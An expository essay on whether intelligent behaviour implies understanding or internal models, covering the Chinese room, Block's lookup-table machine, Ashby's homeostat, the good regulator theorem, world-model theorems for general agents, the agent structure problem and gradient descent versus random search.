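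Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. He receives three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols across batches by shape and for handing back certain symbols in response. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. With practice and good rules, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and from outside the two sets of answers look equally good. But he understands only the English stories. Searle concluded that a computer running the program understands nothing either, since it has nothing that he lacks.

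The most common objection, which Searle called the systems reply, is that the man is one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stores of symbols, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes it as the charge that the example leads people to mistake the man for the thing that is supposed to understand.

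Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him. He would still understand no Chinese, so Searle concluded that nothing in him would understand it either.

That last step does not follow in general. A person's immune system can distinguish a virus from the body's own cells even if the person has never heard of the virus. Searle considered a version of this reply in which the man contains one subsystem that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He objected that the two are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He added that if any process with inputs, outputs and a program between them counted as understanding, a stomach would count too.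 John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had written that machines as simple as thermostats could be said to have beliefs. Searle thought this result refuted any theory that implied it, because such a theory could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from livers.

Searle's comparison with the stomach is unfair to the systems reply, because its defenders were impressed by answers to questions about hamburgers, and stomachs don't answer questions. But Searle was right that the answers are their only evidence, and that the dispute was about whether such evidence is enough. His own evidence is no better, because he appeals to what the man would notice, and the man does the work of a component. If Dennett is right about how to divide up an intelligent system, we should expect a component not to understand the task.

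The scale of the example also makes intuition a poor guide. If a program took a billion elementary steps to produce an answer, a man performing one step a second would need about 32 years to carry them out. People imagining the room picture a clerk with a rulebook, which is nothing like a process of that size.

Searle then moved the room into a robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a television camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but nobody tells him this. He described himself as the robot's homunculus but said that, "unlike the traditional homunculus", he does not know what is going on. The traditional little man has all the understanding that needed explaining, whereas Searle's is intelligent but uses his intelligence on the robot's task only to follow the rules.

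Searle never claimed that understanding needs a part that understands. In another version of the Chinese room, the man opens and closes valves on water pipes that copy the firing of a Chinese speaker's nerve cells. Neither the individual valves nor the individual nerve cells understand Chinese. Searle held that nerve cells together can understand because of their biological and chemical powers, which a program by itself lacks. He called it an empirical question whether other materials might have these powers. But he gave no test for them, so the argument offers little help in judging whether an unfamiliar system understands.

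### A billion people running one mind

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block used intelligent parts to make a similar case. He argued against functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between inputs, outputs and other mental states. The simplest version describes a mind with a table. Each entry gives the system's output and next state for a particular current state and input.

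Block imagined a human body with a hollow head full of little men. A card on the wall shows the current state, and lights show signals from the sense organs. One man's only job is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card shows G and light 17 comes on. Another man handles the table's entry for G and a different light. If the table describes a particular person correctly, the body behaves as that person would.

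In the second version, the government of China agrees to run a mind for an hour. It gives a billion citizens two-way radios that connect them to one another and to an artificial body, and satellites display the system's current state. In Block's text each citizen does the job of one table entry, though people who retell the story often change this to one nerve cell. Block doubted that such a system would have any mental states, especially that it would feel anything. So the example bears more on whether a whole could feel pain than on whether it could solve problems.

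The number of homunculi needed depends on whether each one stands for a table entry or a nerve cell. Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987) reports Paul and Patricia Churchland's reply that an adequate table would need at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ homunculi. That is about the number of combinations of a hundred million on-off switches. A billion entries cover the combinations of only about thirty switches, counting inputs and internal states together.

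If nobody can picture the population that the example needs, an intuition about what it would or wouldn't feel is weak evidence. This objection doesn't apply to the nerve-cell version, since a human brain has somewhat under a hundred billion nerve cells and one can at least imagine that many people. Block admitted that the intuition was fallible, because a lump of grey matter doesn't look like a promising place for feelings either. But he said the cases differ because people know they have brains and know that they feel.

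Hilary Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that nothing capable of pain can consist of parts that separately have the kind of organisation that gives rise to pain. This would rule out a swarm of bees as a single sufferer. The stipulation is nearly the opposite of the homunculus theory, since under it no mind can have minds as parts. Block answered with another story, in which tiny people in a distant region build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them to imitate ordinary matter. A traveller settles there, eats the local food, and after a few years consists mostly of spaceships. His nerve cells work as before, so Block saw no reason to think he had stopped feeling or thinking.

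He concluded that the important question is how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole. Any claim about intelligent parts needs the same qualification. Every citizen in the national mind can understand, choose and plan, but the system uses only their ability to press the right button. Their intelligence doesn't explain what the body does, just as the pilots' intelligence doesn't explain what the traveller thinks.

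### A machine that looks up its replies

Despite Searle's argument and the billion citizens, a defender of the whole system can still insist that intelligence is nothing more than good enough behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block designed a machine to refute this. He started from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first improved the test as a definition of intelligence, so that it didn't depend on how gullible the judges are. On the improved version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

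He had good reason to worry about judges. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a ready-made question. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

Block's machine needs no such tricks. A large team of programmers writes down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. They might base that side on Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer has already thought of every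 clever thing it types.

No one could build the lookup table. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters, or about 10¹⁴³. Most are gibberish, but the machine needs replies to those too, because a judge could type them. If every atom in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰) could store one string, storing the opening remarks alone would take about 10⁶³ universes. For an hour's conversation, Block assumed 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ possibilities for each, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

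McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowed remarks of up to 500 characters, mostly built from 10,000 common words, and estimated that there are about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn. His figure for the possible sequences of remarks over fifty turns is about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but multiplying it out gives a number closer to 10¹⁸⁴⁰⁰.

Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. If a machine could meet the definition without being intelligent, the definition is wrong, however large the machine would have to be. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he called psychologism. On this view, a Martian with a mind that works quite differently from a human one might still be intelligent, but looking up a complete stored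 answer does not count as intelligence.

Block supported this with the example of a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Each time one of them moves, the man makes the same move against the other. He seems to be a genius until we learn his method. His good moves are then no evidence of skill, because the grandmasters thought of them all.

An example from arithmetic makes it easier to see what the machine lacks. One person looks up √2 in a table of square roots. Another guesses 1, divides 2 by the guess and averages the result with the guess, which gives 1.5. Repeating this gives 1.4167 and then 1.414216, close to the true value of 1.414214. The two people may give the same answer for any number in the table. But a table for all ten-digit numbers has to be ten thousand times as long as one for all six-digit numbers, while the averaging rule stays the same length. McDermott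 gives an example from conversation, in which a judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. The table needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge might give, whereas a program with one place to store a name can use the same branches for all of them.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that Block misidentified the fault, and traces the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If this is right, someone could agree with Block that the machine is not intelligent and still judge intelligence by behaviour alone.

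McDermott questions whether the table is really unintelligent. Suppose a program modelled Aunt Bertha's mind accurately and had whatever mental states a program can have. Programmers often speed up a program by "unrolling" a loop, which means replacing an instruction to repeat a step with several copies of the step. Since the conversation lasts only an hour, one could unroll the whole program until it became Block's table, a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, reply with that". McDermott argues that the program does not obviously stop being intelligent at any point in this process. He thinks people find the table stupid because they compare the lookup mechanism with a person, when they should consider the table as a whole. He finds the same error in Searle's Chinese room argument.

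The argument shows that a table need not come from a team of programmers. But a long series of small changes can turn one thing into something quite different, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. The unrolling also has to work out Aunt Bertha's reply to every possible remark, so it carries out in advance the steps that the original program would have carried out in conversation. McDermott calls these transformations mindless, but each step of the original program is equally mindless. If such steps amount to thinking when the program takes them in reply to a judge, they presumably also do when the unrolling takes them in advance, and the finished table would then be a record of that earlier thinking.

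In practice, the size of the table supports Turing's position more than Block's. No table that fits inside a skull or a building can hold a reply to everything a judge might say, so a system that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge brings up must produce many of its replies in a way that needs less storage. Good conversation is strong evidence against pure lookup, although many other processes could still produce it. Some theorems try to infer inner structure from behaviour more exactly.

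### Whose intelligence the homeostat uses

Block's complaint that the intelligence belonged to the programmers might seem to apply to the homeostat too. Ashby decided how far a magnet could swing before its uniselector moved, and without that decision the machine would have had no goal.

Block wrote that if engineers gave a machine general means of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is although the parents did a great deal to produce it. The conversation machine is different because the programmers thought of each reply. By this standard the homeostat's solutions are its own. Ashby specified what counted as failure, but he did not know which uniselector positions would avoid it, and he had not thought of the glass fibre when he built the machine. That doesn't make the homeostat intelligent. Block thought intelligence required a certain richness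 of processing, which he could not define, and four magnets with random switches can hardly have it.

Suppose an engineer recorded the setting that suited each arrangement of the homeostat's connections they tested, then built a lookup version that went straight to the recorded setting. It would outperform the original on every recorded arrangement because it would make no wrong trials. But the signs of the sixteen connections alone allow 65,536 arrangements, even with their strengths fixed and no magnets joined, and the lookup version would have no setting for any arrangement the engineer had left out. The original also stores settings, in its tables of random numbers, but nobody has matched them to arrangements in advance, so it finds a suitable one by trial as it runs.

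Even the aim can come from something very simple. Ashby imagined a light-seeking homeostat on wheels. It would seek red places if it had a red filter in front of its receptor, and green places if the filter were green. He thought sex hormones might work similarly. A hormone level in the blood that is just high or low could switch a mammal between two elaborate kinds of behaviour, because the complexity is in the nervous system the hormone acts on.

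Ashby held that in animals natural selection sets the limits, in place of a designer. He based this on the truism that the dead cannot breed, and added a parallel truism about the nervous system, that what is unstable tends to destroy itself. Neither truism involves anyone who understands what the limits are for.

The limits do hold information about the conditions in which earlier generations lived and died. A liking for sweet things served people well when sugar was scarce, and it persists where sugar is cheap and does harm. One would expect this from a process that keeps what has worked, regardless of why it worked. So part of an ultrastable animal's competence does come from outside it, from a search that took many generations, but that search involved no more understanding than the uniselectors' search does.

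The homeostat does not support the view that a whole system can understand. The whole machine regains its stability, which no single part can do, but it does not need a concept of stability to do so. Searle could accept everything Ashby said about it and still hold that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese.

### The whole circuit and its competent parts

Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist who attended the Macy conferences, took a much broader view of what can have a mind. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972) he described a man felling a tree. Each stroke of the axe depends on the shape of the cut left by the previous stroke, so the corrections run in a circle through the tree, eyes, brain, muscles and axe. Bateson held that mind belongs to this whole circuit, and that drawing a line at the man's skin would cut across the process to be explained. He also asked whether the self of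 a blind man tapping along the street with a stick ends at the handle, at the tip or somewhere between.

Bateson was right that the accuracy of the strokes depends on the whole circuit. A man who could neither see nor feel the cut would soon miss the cut. Ashby similarly counted the trainer and the surroundings as parts of the system. But if every self-correcting circuit has a mind, then so does a room with a thermostat, and Searle's objection to McCarthy applies again.

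Bateson's account also hides a difference between the parts. The woodcutter could fell another tree with another axe, but someone who had never used an axe would do badly even with the original tree and axe. The skill can be seen only when the circuit is complete, but most of it stays with the man when he moves to a new tree and axe.

Some biologists, including Michael Levin, argue instead that an animal's cells and tissues are themselves competent. Michael Timothy Bennett (not the neuroscientist who wrote with Hacker) builds on this view in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024). He describes cells and tissues as pursuing goals at their own scale, and contrasts them with a computer's processors, which can divide up the work without having any control of their own.

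Bennett measures intelligence by how efficiently a system adapts, and argues that adaptability at a higher level is limited by how much freedom remains at the levels below. A swarm of drones that follows one leader falls apart if the leader is lost. If each drone adjusts to its neighbours, the swarm can survive the loss of any drone. He says such examples build intuition but do not prove the claim, and he offers a theorem for it within his own mathematical framework.

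In that framework, parts form a collective if at least one policy, or way of behaving, is acceptable to them all. Suppose one cell accepts policies 1, 2 and 3, a second accepts 2, 3 and 4, and a third accepts 3, 4 and 5. All three can follow policy 3. If a constraint from above stops the second cell from following policy 3, the three no longer share a policy, though the first two can still co-operate on policy 2 without the third. Bennett compares this, only as an analogy, to cancer, in which some cells keep behaving in a way that no longer suits the body.

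Competent cells would change Ashby's picture more than contradict it. The homeostat's relays and coils do nothing useful on their own, so the machine as a whole has to do all the searching. If an animal's parts already keep themselves in order, the animal only has to co-ordinate them, which should be quicker. But a cell can be good at one task and not at another. A muscle cell that regulates its own calcium very well has no information about whether the arm is pulling a throttle open or shut, which was Ashby's point about the engine-driver's neurons. A cell's competence also needs explaining, and looking for an explanation leads to membranes and proteins, which have no goals at any scale.

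## Does successful regulation require a model inside the regulator?

The homeostat recovers its stability without any information about what disturbed it, which suggests that a system can do well without any knowledge of its environment. Eighteen years after *Design for a Brain*, Ashby seemed to argue the opposite in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). Conant and Ashby claimed to prove that anything that controls a system as well and as simply as possible must be a model of it, and concluded that the brain must model its environment.

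### The theorem and its proof

One of their examples is an airport. The disturbances include snow and mechanical emergencies. The states of the system include the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks. The responses are what happens in the control tower. A state and a response together determine an outcome, and by their definition the regulator succeeds when the outcomes are as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by the entropy

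H = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and greatest if all outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and a regulator can heat a room, do nothing or cool it. In this simple case the disturbance and the state are the same thing, the weather. The room's temperature is the outcome:

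| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 °C | 10 °C | 0 °C |
| Mild | 30 °C | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| Hot | 40 °C | 30 °C | 20 °C |

If the regulator never does anything, the temperature is 10, 20 or 30 °C equally often, and its entropy is about 1.58 bits. If the regulator heats in cold weather, cools in hot weather and otherwise does nothing, the temperature is always 20 °C and its entropy is zero. No other rule achieves this, because 20 °C is the only temperature that appears in all three rows.

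The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so there is a mapping from states to responses.

Suppose the regulator tosses a coin in cold weather to decide between heating and doing nothing, and otherwise follows the best rule. The room is then at 20 °C five times in six and at 10 °C one time in six, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy, so the regulator would do better to always heat in cold weather. In general, a regulator that lets one state lead to two different outcomes can't be optimal.

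An optimal regulator can respond to the same state in different ways if the outcome is the same. If a cut-out stopped the heater at 20 °C in mild weather, heating and doing nothing would have the same result, and the regulator could choose between them at random without loss. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. Removing the random choice leaves one response for each state, which is a mapping from states to responses.

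### How little the model has to contain

Such a mapping is much less than most people mean by a model. If the room were so well insulated that it stayed at 20 °C in any weather, the simplest optimal regulator would never do anything. It would still count as a model of the weather, as would any inert object. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *General agents contain world models*, pointing out that the mapping can assign the same action to every state.

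Conant and Ashby knew that the word "model" is hard to define. They considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights and a map of a subway, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They noted that seemingly almost any assertion, including their own title, could be made true by adjusting the definitions. Still, they thought their definition covered a case worth proving a theorem about. In their summary they claim an isomorphism, which normally means a one-to-one correspondence, but they prove only that there is a mapping.

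In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He noticed that the regulator in the paper's diagram receives the disturbances, while the one in the proof responds directly to the state of the system. A regulator that has direct access to the state does not need to reconstruct it. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the result correct but trivial, and says it does not support the more interesting claim that optimal action requires a model.

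The proof also measures success oddly, by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lower when they are more predictable. An airport where every aircraft crashed would do perfectly by this measure. Conant and Ashby began with a set of good outcomes, such as the shots that hit a hunter's pheasant, but the proof doesn't use that set.

The theorem conflicts with ultrastability less than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby distinguished regulators that respond to an error from those that respond to its cause. A centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. If ice-cold air blows over the cow, the skin detects the cause, and the blood gets warmer without cooling first. Conant and Ashby called regulation by error primitive and inferior because some variation in the outcome always remains. The homeostat regulates by error, since it changes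 its settings only after a magnet has swung too far.

Once a homeostat has settled, it responds to each combination of magnet angles in one fixed way, so it too has a mapping from states to responses, though not necessarily an optimal one. While it is still searching, its response to the same angles changes whenever a uniselector moves. The theorem describes what the best regulators have in common, and ultrastability is one way a system could acquire a workable mapping without anyone supplying it. Neither implies that a component of the machine describes the world outside it.

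### When a memory has to be a model

Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. He first gave the regulator clues about the state instead of the state itself. Its best response then depends only on how probable the clues make each state. If two different sets of instrument readings both imply a 70 per cent chance of frost, the best response is the same. The ideal regulator therefore behaves as if it worked out the probabilities and then discarded the readings. It need not do so, since some other mechanism might go directly from readings to response. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to cases where chance also affects the outcome, so that heating on a cold day might give 19 °C one time and 21 °C another.

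Wentworth added a memory to force the regulator to contain a model. Suppose a device takes weather readings in the evening and can keep only a short record of them. At midnight it receives the cost of draining the water pipes, and it must decide whether to drain them using only the record and that cost. A burst pipe costs £100. If draining always costs £50, the device should drain whenever frost is more likely than not, so a record of "yes" or "no" is enough, and evenings with a 60 and a 70 per cent chance of frost get the same record.

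But if draining might cost £65, the two records have to differ, because the device should drain after the second evening, when the expected damage is £70, but not after the first, when it is £60. If the cost can be anything from nothing to £100, any difference in the probability changes the right decision at some cost, so the record has to contain the probability. If storage is expensive, the record should contain nothing else.

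The record may be in any code, but it is a model in a much fuller sense than the mapping was, and it sits in an identifiable part of the device. Wentworth's proof requires that the regulator make optimal decisions, that its information arrive in at least two stages, that storing information use scarce resources, and that the later information be able to set a wide enough variety of tasks. The homeostat has one fixed task and nothing to remember for a later one, so the result does not apply to it. Animals face varied tasks with limited memories, so the theorem gives a reason to expect models in their brains. It does not prove that the models are there, because animals rarely make optimal decisions.

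### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, wanted a theorem that covered every successful regulator, including simple robots that appear to have no model. They start from a set of good joint states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if some of these states form a group that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. This is close to Ashby's definition of stability.

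Suppose a heater warms a room by 1 °C a minute when it is on, and the room cools by 1 °C a minute when it is off. The heater turns on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, so the temperature each minute is 19, 20, 21, 20, 19 °C, and so on. The room is at 19 or 20 °C while the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 °C while it is off.

An observer can treat these pairs as what the heater "believes" in each condition. The beliefs also update correctly. If the heater is on and the room is at 19 or 20 °C, a minute later it will be at 20 or 21 °C. If the sensor then reads 21 °C, the heater turns off, and the new belief, "20 or 21", is true. If the sensor reads 20 °C, the heater stays on, and "19 or 20" is also true, though less exact than the reading. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget in this way.

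Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can assign it beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The result also holds for agents that regulate their own internal condition, as Ashby's animals do, and even for a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" that the door is in an acceptable position never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues conclude that every good regulator has a model but that some of these models are trivial, and they leave the exact distinction to later work.

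They also say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. Another observer could assign the heater different beliefs, so the theorem gives no reason to look inside the heater for a part that represents the room. The heater's switch is either on or off, and the observer supplies the list of temperatures that goes with each position.

### What an agent's choices reveal

The heater has one goal, but people and many robots can pursue a wide range of goals. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether an agent that handles many goals must have learned how its world works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that sensing and acting can produce intelligent behaviour without internal representations.

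The agent lives in a world with a finite number of states, any of which it can eventually reach from any other. Each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The agent can see which state it is in and doesn't act at random. Its goals are sequences of steps, or choices between such sequences, and the depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

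Richens and colleagues show that someone who watches such an agent choose between goals can work out the probabilities of its actions' results. Suppose a robot works in a building with a faulty lift, which takes it to the third floor with probability 0.3 when it presses the button for that floor. An experimenter tells the robot to turn left or right and then press the button ten times, returning to the ground floor after each trip. The robot succeeds if it turns left and reaches the third floor at most r times, or if it turns right and reaches it more than r times.

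The robot should choose whichever is more likely. The chance of reaching the third floor at most twice in ten rides is 38 per cent, and the chance of at most three times is 65 per cent. A perfect robot therefore turns right when r is 0, 1 or 2, and left when r is 3 or more. An experimenter who sees the robot switch direction between 2 and 3 can infer that the lift's probability is between about 0.26 and 0.35, without using the lift. With a hundred rides, the range would be about 0.01 wide.

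Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a full description of the world's behaviour. For an imperfect agent, the error in each estimated probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where P is the true probability. For the lift, with a failure rate of 10 per cent and goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 0.07. At depth 10,001 it is at most about 0.007.

The result does not apply to agents that aim only at the next step. A robot choosing a button to maximize its chance of reaching the third floor on its next move needs to know which button is best, but not whether that button works 30 or 90 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent put no useful limits on such probabilities.

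They also tried the method on a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals no matter how long they trained, so the guarantee did not apply. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. An agent allowed to fail half the time could choose left or right by tossing a coin, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The paper also showed that the theorem holds when the agent cannot see which state it is in. In the example, the robot has no deadline, so it would eventually complete its ten rides even if it wandered blindly. Only the first turn requires knowledge.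 The robot could even achieve the goal without knowing that it had. If the goals concerned only what the robot could observe, it might succeed without knowing anything about the building.

The assumption that an agent is competent at every goal is strong. *World Models in Pieces* argues that no agent can be uniformly reliable on all possible goals in a complex environment, and proposes testing whether an agent has an accurate model of particular important transitions, such as opening a key door. An agent might model some of these transitions very well and the rest of its environment poorly.

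None of this contradicts Ashby, because the theorem is about agents that already do well when given a goal. A homeostat with a new goal would have to start its search again. Ultrastability replaces knowledge with repeated trials, and the theorem applies where an agent must succeed without them.

### A model in the whole or in a part

Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's policy, the actions it would take for every goal and history. They point out that this does not show the agent uses a model to plan. A policy is a property of the whole agent, and the proof works for any mechanism that produces it.

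It would work even for a version of Block's lookup table that stored actions instead of replies. The number 0.3 would not appear anywhere in the table, but one could estimate it from where the entries for the lift change from "right" to "left", just as one could estimate the length of the lunar day from a tide table that never mentions the Moon. The information is in each table as a whole, and no single entry is a model of the lift or the Moon.

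Suppose the lift is repaired and its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6. A robot that stores this number in one place and calculates its choices from it needs only one correction to choose well for every goal that involves the lift, while the lookup table needs a separate correction for every entry that depended on the old value. A part is therefore a model in a useful sense if changing it consistently alters all the decisions that depend on the thing it represents. To check this, one has to open the system and change the part, as researchers have done with the apparent planners in some neural networks.

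People who disagree about whether an agent "has a world model" may mean different things by the term. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it now covers predictive models, video generators and learned simulators, and one can view even a bare policy as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues have proved that sufficiently general agents contain a world model in this broad sense, but not that any component of the agent is one.

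### The agent structure problem

Scott Garrabrant asked in a short 2019 post whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, that is, whether one can infer a system's parts from its behaviour. Wentworth took up the question in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and offered a bounty for progress. Alex Altair led a group that tried to state the problem precisely, and *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) describes the attempt.

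Altair uses "agent-like behaviour" to mean steering events towards a particular result in a wide range of environments. In his working idea of agent-like structure, a system has a model of the world that improves with observation, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that selects the preferred result. In the terms used for Ashby's machines, such a system has an inner search and at least two kinds of intelligent part. The question is when good enough behaviour guarantees that a system has these parts.

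The test environments have to be varied. A robot that follows the left-hand wall will get out of any maze without loops, and it needs no map or plan. If the test used only such mazes, this heuristic would get a perfect score.

A lookup table is a more general counterexample, since for any successful agent there could be a table that gives the same actions. Altair proposes excluding tables by limiting the length of a system's description. A full table of actions, like Block's table of conversations, needs a row for every possible history, and no short program could contain all those rows. But if the limit is too tight, it will exclude agents as well.

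Another way to exclude tables is to add environments that their makers left out. An agent with a model may still be able to work out what to do in those environments. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) similarly argues that a system that relies on stored answers can respond to a new kind of goal only by naive interpolation between them.

Altair hopes for a theorem that would give the least agent structure a system could have, given its size, running time and performance. He says his group does not yet have even a conjecture, because terms such as "structure" are still undefined. *Agent structure problem*, a summary by Altair and Cifuentes's research group, Dovetail, adds that a negative answer would also be useful. It would mean that some systems could perform reliably in many environments without being agents inside, and the group expects such systems to be less dangerous.

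The homeostat is an awkward case for any such theorem because it has no model of the world and no planner, yet is hard to exclude. A limit on length does not exclude it, because its description is short. Adding environments excludes a table but not the homeostat, which copes with changes that nobody planned for, such as the glass fibre. Running the test for longer may even favour it. A homeostat that fails for the first thousand minutes and then finds a lasting setting will have succeeded for 99.9 per cent of the first million minutes.

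Ultrastability relies on a search that takes far too long in a large system and may be fatal in a dangerous environment. A theorem that good behaviour requires a planner would therefore have to limit both the size of the system and the number of mistakes it may make while it learns.

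## A neural network under training compared with the homeostat

A homeostat with a thousand fully joined units would never settle, yet programmers now find good settings for networks with billions of connections. They use gradient descent, which contains no more understanding of the task than a uniselector does. It works because each change of setting depends on information about the error, whereas the homeostat's relay registers only that a magnet has moved too far.

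An artificial neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by its weights, adds the products and passes on the total, usually after a simple operation such as replacing a negative total with zero. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. A programmer supplies examples with correct outputs, and a formula, the loss, that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model, the correct output is usually just the next word of a text that somebody has already written. The training program works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

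w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is its slope with respect to the weight w, and η is the step size.

### Two weights, solved both ways

Suppose a network has one input and two weights in a row. It multiplies the input x by a, multiplies the result by b, and outputs abx. The task is to output −0.5 when the input is 1, so the loss is

L = (ab + 0.5)²

and the two slopes are

∂L/∂a = 2(ab + 0.5)b

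∂L/∂b = 2(ab + 0.5)a

Whether a should rise or fall depends on the sign of b, much as the right movement of the tongue depends on the jaws. The slope for a accounts for this because it contains b. In a network with many layers, the backpropagation algorithm finds all the slopes by carrying the error backwards from the output, one layer at a time.

With a step size of 0.25, training from a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 goes like this:

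| Step | a | b | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.43 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.53 | −0.35 | −0.18 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.71 | −0.60 | −0.43 | 0.005 |

Weight a falls while b is positive. Once b is negative, a has to rise again, and it does.

A homeostat would draw both weights at random from between −1 and 1 until the output was close enough, say within 0.1 of −0.5. About 7 per cent of draws succeed, so the search takes about 14 draws on average. Since a gradient step needs more arithmetic than a draw, neither method has much advantage here. Random search does better if both weights start at exactly zero, because both slopes are then zero and gradient descent never moves.

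The difference between random search and gradient descent appears when the problem grows. If ten such pairs all had to be right at once, random search would need about 350 billion draws. Gradient descent would still need ten steps from the same starting weights, because the total loss is the sum of ten separate losses and each step lowers all of them. It keeps partial successes without Ashby's temporary walls because every small improvement lowers the loss.

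### Item by item

| | Homeostat | Network under training |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Positions of the uniselectors | Weights |
| What triggers a change | A magnet passes its limit | The loss has a slope |
| Kind of change | A jump to an unrelated value | A small step that should lower the loss |
| When changes occur | Only after failure | After every batch of examples |
| When changes stop | When the magnets stay within limits | When the programmer ends the training |

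An output of −0.43 would end the random search, but gradient descent would continue towards −0.5. A homeostat therefore keeps the first setting that passes, however barely, while a network goes on improving after its answers are acceptable.

The comparison is weakest between the loss and the essential variables. An organism dies if its essential variables go too far outside their limits, but a high loss does not harm a network. *Need is All You Need* (2022) criticizes earlier "homeostatic" networks on similar grounds. Their designers chose a quantity for the system to keep in range, but the system could do nothing that endangered itself. The same criticism applies to the homeostat.

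The homeostat is held back less by its fixed stock of random values than by choosing among them blindly. In *Slot Machines* (2021), each connection of a network could also take only a few fixed random values, much like a uniselector, but training used gradients to choose among them. With eight values per connection, a six-layer network classified small photographs better than the same network trained in the usual way.

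### Guessing the weights of larger networks

Researchers have also tested blind choice on neural networks, using a method called Guess & Check. They draw all the weights at random and redraw them until the network fits its training examples. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the average number of draws is 1/p, as in the homeostat. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) notes that a random function fits n yes-or-no examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about one in 4.3 billion for 32 examples. Networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, so they are more likely than a random function to fit the examples when the task is simple.

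Speed aside, two settings that fit the training examples equally well may perform differently on new ones. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies this in matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for a network. It proves that guessed settings do worse on new cases as the layers get wider, until they are no better than settings drawn without looking at the training data. Under somewhat different assumptions, guessed settings improve as layers are added, until they are perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout the paper's experiments.

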